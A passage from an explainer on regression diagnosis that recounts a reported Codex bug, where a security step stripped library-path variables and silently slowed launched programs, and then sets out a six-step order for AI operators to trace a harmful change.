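The investigation missed at least one fault. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, the outside developer johnzfitch describes reporting it to OpenAI on 8 January 2026. Each time Codex started, a security step deleted certain settings, called environment variables, that tell programs where to find shared code. On some computers, programs launched by Codex could then no longer find fast mathematical libraries or the software for graphics processors, and they switched to slower substitutes without any error message. In johnzfitch's benchmark, a calculation took 2.71 seconds instead of 0.24.

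OpenAI confirmed the fault in its release notes for version 0.80.0, where it mentioned slowdowns of more than tenfold and thanked johnzfitch for the investigation. In a note attached to the fix, OpenAI said it had added the step as a precaution, not in response to a known security problem.

OpenAI's 2025 code log dates the original change to 30 September. According to johnzfitch, the first affected release was version 0.43.0, on 1 October, but OpenAI's release notes list the change under version 0.44.0.

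The October tests covered client versions from before and after this change. Both would have performed equally well on a computer that didn't need the deleted settings, so comparing versions there could not have revealed the fault. The fault appeared only when the new version ran on a computer that needed those settings, so finding it required testing that combination. Debug builds, which programmers run to look for errors, also lacked the security step, so an engineer using one would not have seen the problem.

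There is no evidence that this fault explains the general complaints about Codex. Those complaints date from around the launch on 15 September, about two weeks before OpenAI added the security step, and the step affected only certain computing environments. The fault could have caused some of the slow tasks that users reported in October, but neither OpenAI nor johnzfitch estimates how many.

### A working order

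johnzfitch found the fault by first linking the security change to a cluster of reports about missing settings, then running an experiment to reproduce it. The same order makes sense for an AI operator with many candidate changes, because it could seldom afford to test them in every combination:

1. Stop serious harm, if necessary by rolling back everything recent. Save the suspect versions, prompts and request records first if this causes no delay.
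2. List every candidate change with its dates and exposure, including feature flags, serving software and updates by outside suppliers.
3. Use time series, divided into slices where possible, to produce a shortlist.
4. Replay recorded requests through the old and current versions. If the current version reproduces the harm, test the shortlisted changes by ablation or in combination.
5. If the harm doesn't appear in replay, run a small randomised test on live traffic, provided the risk to users is acceptable.
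6. Withdraw the guilty change by itself and check that the outcome series returns to the level the experiment predicted.

An analyst should drop a change from the shortlist only when its timing or exposure clearly doesn't fit the harm, and not just because another change has a larger estimated effect. Keeping a harmless change requires some extra testing, but testing can't identify the harmful change if the analyst has left it off.

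The final check can show that the explanation is incomplete. In the eight-combination example, the appliance maker would expect the harmful share to settle near 0.6% after it withdraws the tool. If the share settles at 1.5% instead, the tool may still have caused some of the harm, but either there is another cause or the replay doesn't match live use.
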